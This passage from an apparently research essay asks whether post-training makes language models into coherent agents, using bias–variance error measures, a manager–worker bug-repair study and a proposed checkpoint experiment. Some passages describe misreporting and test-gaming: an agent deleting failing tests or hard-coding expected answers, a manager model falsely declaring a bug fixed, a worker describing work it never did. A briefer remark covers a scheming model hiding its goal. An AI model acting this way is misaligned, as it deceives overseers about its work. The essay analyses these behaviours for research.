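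Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to learn to act as if they were. This is close to the view that post-training assembles an agent. But every language model they evaluated had already been post-trained, so their experiments can't show whether post-training made the models' errors more or less coherent.

### Consistent errors without a consistent goal

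Bias is poor evidence of a wrong goal because many consistent errors have more ordinary causes. A model that learned an outdated version of a programming library will make the same mistake in every run. So will a model that misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way each time. Both models have high bias and no variance, even though they are pursuing only the task.

A consistent goal can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make the tests pass. In one run it might repair the bug, in another delete the failing test, and in a third write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The goal is the same each time, but the agent's code would pass a hidden set of tests in some runs and fail in others, and the difference would count as variance.

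Critics have raised similar objections. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never goes wrong. The same critic points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

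Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, has replied that bias is meaningful only relative to a defined objective. He also argues that scheming by a model against its developers would show up as bias, because the model would consistently reach an outcome they did not want. That holds if the tests include situations where the hidden goal changes the result. On ordinary science questions, a scheming model could answer correctly, leaving no errors to analyse.

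As a test of unity, the measure is most useful for assessing coordination. High variance on a task that a model sometimes completes shows that the model doesn't reliably combine the skills it has. To learn about goals, researchers would need to offer the model different routes to the same outcome and see whether it keeps choosing that outcome.

### Splitting one task between two models

Another way to study a unified agent is to divide its job between models. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) split software repair between a manager and a worker. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read and write text but had no access to the code. The worker, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, could open files, edit them and run commands. In the full procedure, the manager asked for specific information, wrote a plan from the worker's reports, and reviewed the repair. The worker had some freedom on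 its first attempt and strict instructions after that.

Liu tested the arrangements on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection of real bug reports. The token figures are Liu's estimates per task.

| Arrangement | Tasks | Solved | Sonnet 4.6 tokens | GPT-5-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 manages GPT-5-mini | 200 | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 200 | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
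| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 199 | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 200 | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini alone, smaller sample | 50 | 44% | 0 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini manages GPT-5-mini | 50 | 42% | 0 | 75,000 |

The managed pair did about as well as the stronger model alone, so a repair can succeed without one model doing both the planning and the editing. Much of the coordination came from ordinary code, which controlled when exploring stopped and editing started. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a model plus its "harness", another word for scaffold. By that definition, the whole system can be coordinated even if neither model is.

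Liu attributes the failures to training. Current models learn to reason and act in one continuous session, so a manager tries to investigate for itself and a worker goes beyond its instructions. In early versions, a manager with access to the code often declared that the bug was already fixed. When given a broad instruction, GPT-5-mini sometimes described what it was going to do but never did it.

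The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Using GPT-5-mini as its own manager lowered the score by one task in 50. The test of giving the manager access to the code used five tasks. The versions with access solved none or one of them, and the first version without access solved two. Liu also reports that when an identical set-up was run twice on ten tasks, it solved five in one run and four in the other.

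There are also simpler explanations. The manager works from summaries, so it can miss important details. In one case, the worker fixed a bug only because it added a parameter missing from the plan. Two experienced programmers would have the same problem if one could never look at the code. A weak manager may also write bad plans because it is bad at diagnosing bugs, regardless of what its training taught it about roles.

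Liu's account also explains the successes, which it attributes to the procedure keeping each model close to what it had learned to do. Without an independent measure of that closeness, the account can fit either result. To test it properly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on records of single agents and another on records of managers and workers, using the same bugs and the same number of tokens, then test both copies in both arrangements. If Liu is right, each copy should have an advantage in the arrangement it was trained for.

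### An experiment on one model's checkpoints

The tests of utilities, errors and divided work all used finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the result. An experiment could settle this by testing one open model at five checkpoints: before mid-training, and after each of mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 32B Think is a good candidate because its intermediate versions are public. A short pilot should come first, because if the model repairs almost no bugs at any stage, there would be nothing to compare.

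Every checkpoint would use the same scaffold, prompts and number of attempts. A structured log like the one in ASAP, opening with an example from an unrelated bug, would suit the base versions. Testing five checkpoints on 100 bugs, with 64 attempts at each bug, would require 32,000 runs, or at most 960,000 steps with a limit of 30 steps per run.

**Coordination.** Each bug would test the model on the whole repair and on three separate steps: finding the faulty file, writing the edit when given the file, and checking and submitting the work when given a correct edit. Suppose a base model succeeds at these steps 80%, 50% and 90% of the time, but completes only 18% of whole repairs. That is half the 36% it would complete if it always moved on to the right step and success at one step didn't affect the next.

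Now suppose post-training raises its success rate to 36%. If the scores on the separate steps haven't changed, the model has become better at combining them. If those scores have risen to 90%, 80% and 100%, its skills would allow a 72% success rate, and it still achieves only half of that. The overall improvement is the same in both cases, but only the first supports the view that post-training organises existing skills.

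**Stable persona.** The model would face the same decision in a chat, during a software repair and in a plain document with no chat formatting. For example, it might have to decide whether to use a quick solution that hides an error from a client. Researchers would compare how often its decisions agree across settings with how often they agree across repeated runs in the same setting. If repeated runs agree 90% of the time and different settings agree 60% of the time, the setting is changing the character's behaviour. The settings should include long emotional conversations, because these drew models away from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis.

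**Goal coherence.** Researchers would ask the model to choose between tasks, showing the options in both orders and including a neutral one, and fit utilities to its choices. They would then give it pairs of tasks, let it work on only one from each pair, and score how often it worked on the one with the higher utility. Half the pairs would appear only in this working stage, so the model couldn't repeat an earlier answer on them.

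The rival views make different predictions, although some of them say little about certain measures.

| Measure | Post-training organises skills | Post-training selects a persona | Post-training creates abilities | The finished model is not unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | Already good in the base model, with small later gains | Base model matches later versions when its prompt describes the right character | Large gains that remain after 64 attempts | No clear prediction |
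| Whole repairs, relative to the steps | Large gain | Most of the gain also appears in the base model with the right character | Little change, because better steps account for the gain | Gain shrinks when the format or setting is unfamiliar |
| Same decisions across settings | Rises, if the view covers persona | Low by default in the base model, high with a described character | No clear prediction | Stays well below agreement between repeated runs |
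| Stated preferences and choice of work | Match more closely, if the view covers goals | Match at every stage when the character is fixed | No clear prediction | Match weakly even at the end |

The most informative comparison is between the finished model and a base model whose prompt describes a patient, expert programmer. If the base model repairs nearly as many bugs, selection is enough to explain the improvement. If it doesn't, the tests of separate steps would show whether it lacks skills or fails to combine them. A poor result with one description wouldn't rule out selection, so researchers would need to try many descriptions and use a separate set of bugs to choose the best one.

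Several confounds could still mislead them:

- Mid-training data may contain records of earlier agents. The first checkpoint helps only if its own pre-training data has been searched for such records.
- A plain log favours the base model and a chat format favours the finished one. Running every checkpoint in both would show how much depends on the format.
- Later checkpoints may write much longer reasoning. Equal attempts would then mean unequal computation, so the results should also appear by number of tokens.
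- The stages differ in their data as well as their loss functions. A gain after supervised fine-tuning might come from the larger models that wrote the examples.
- Reinforcement learning comes last, so its effect depends on the stages before it. Extra branches that skip one stage would help to separate the effects.
- The model may have read the published repairs during training, which makes bugs reported after its data ends a safer choice.
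- Preference tuning may teach a model to deny having preferences. Its answers would become neutral while its choice of work stayed the same.
- Error-incoherence can rise just because a model passes more tests. Bias and variance need separate figures at every checkpoint.

Olmo 3's post-training also consisted largely of mathematics, short programs, instructions and chat. If its coordination on long repairs barely improved, the reason could be that it was never trained on them. The same experiment would be a stronger test on a model with extensive reinforcement learning on agent tasks, if its developers released every checkpoint.
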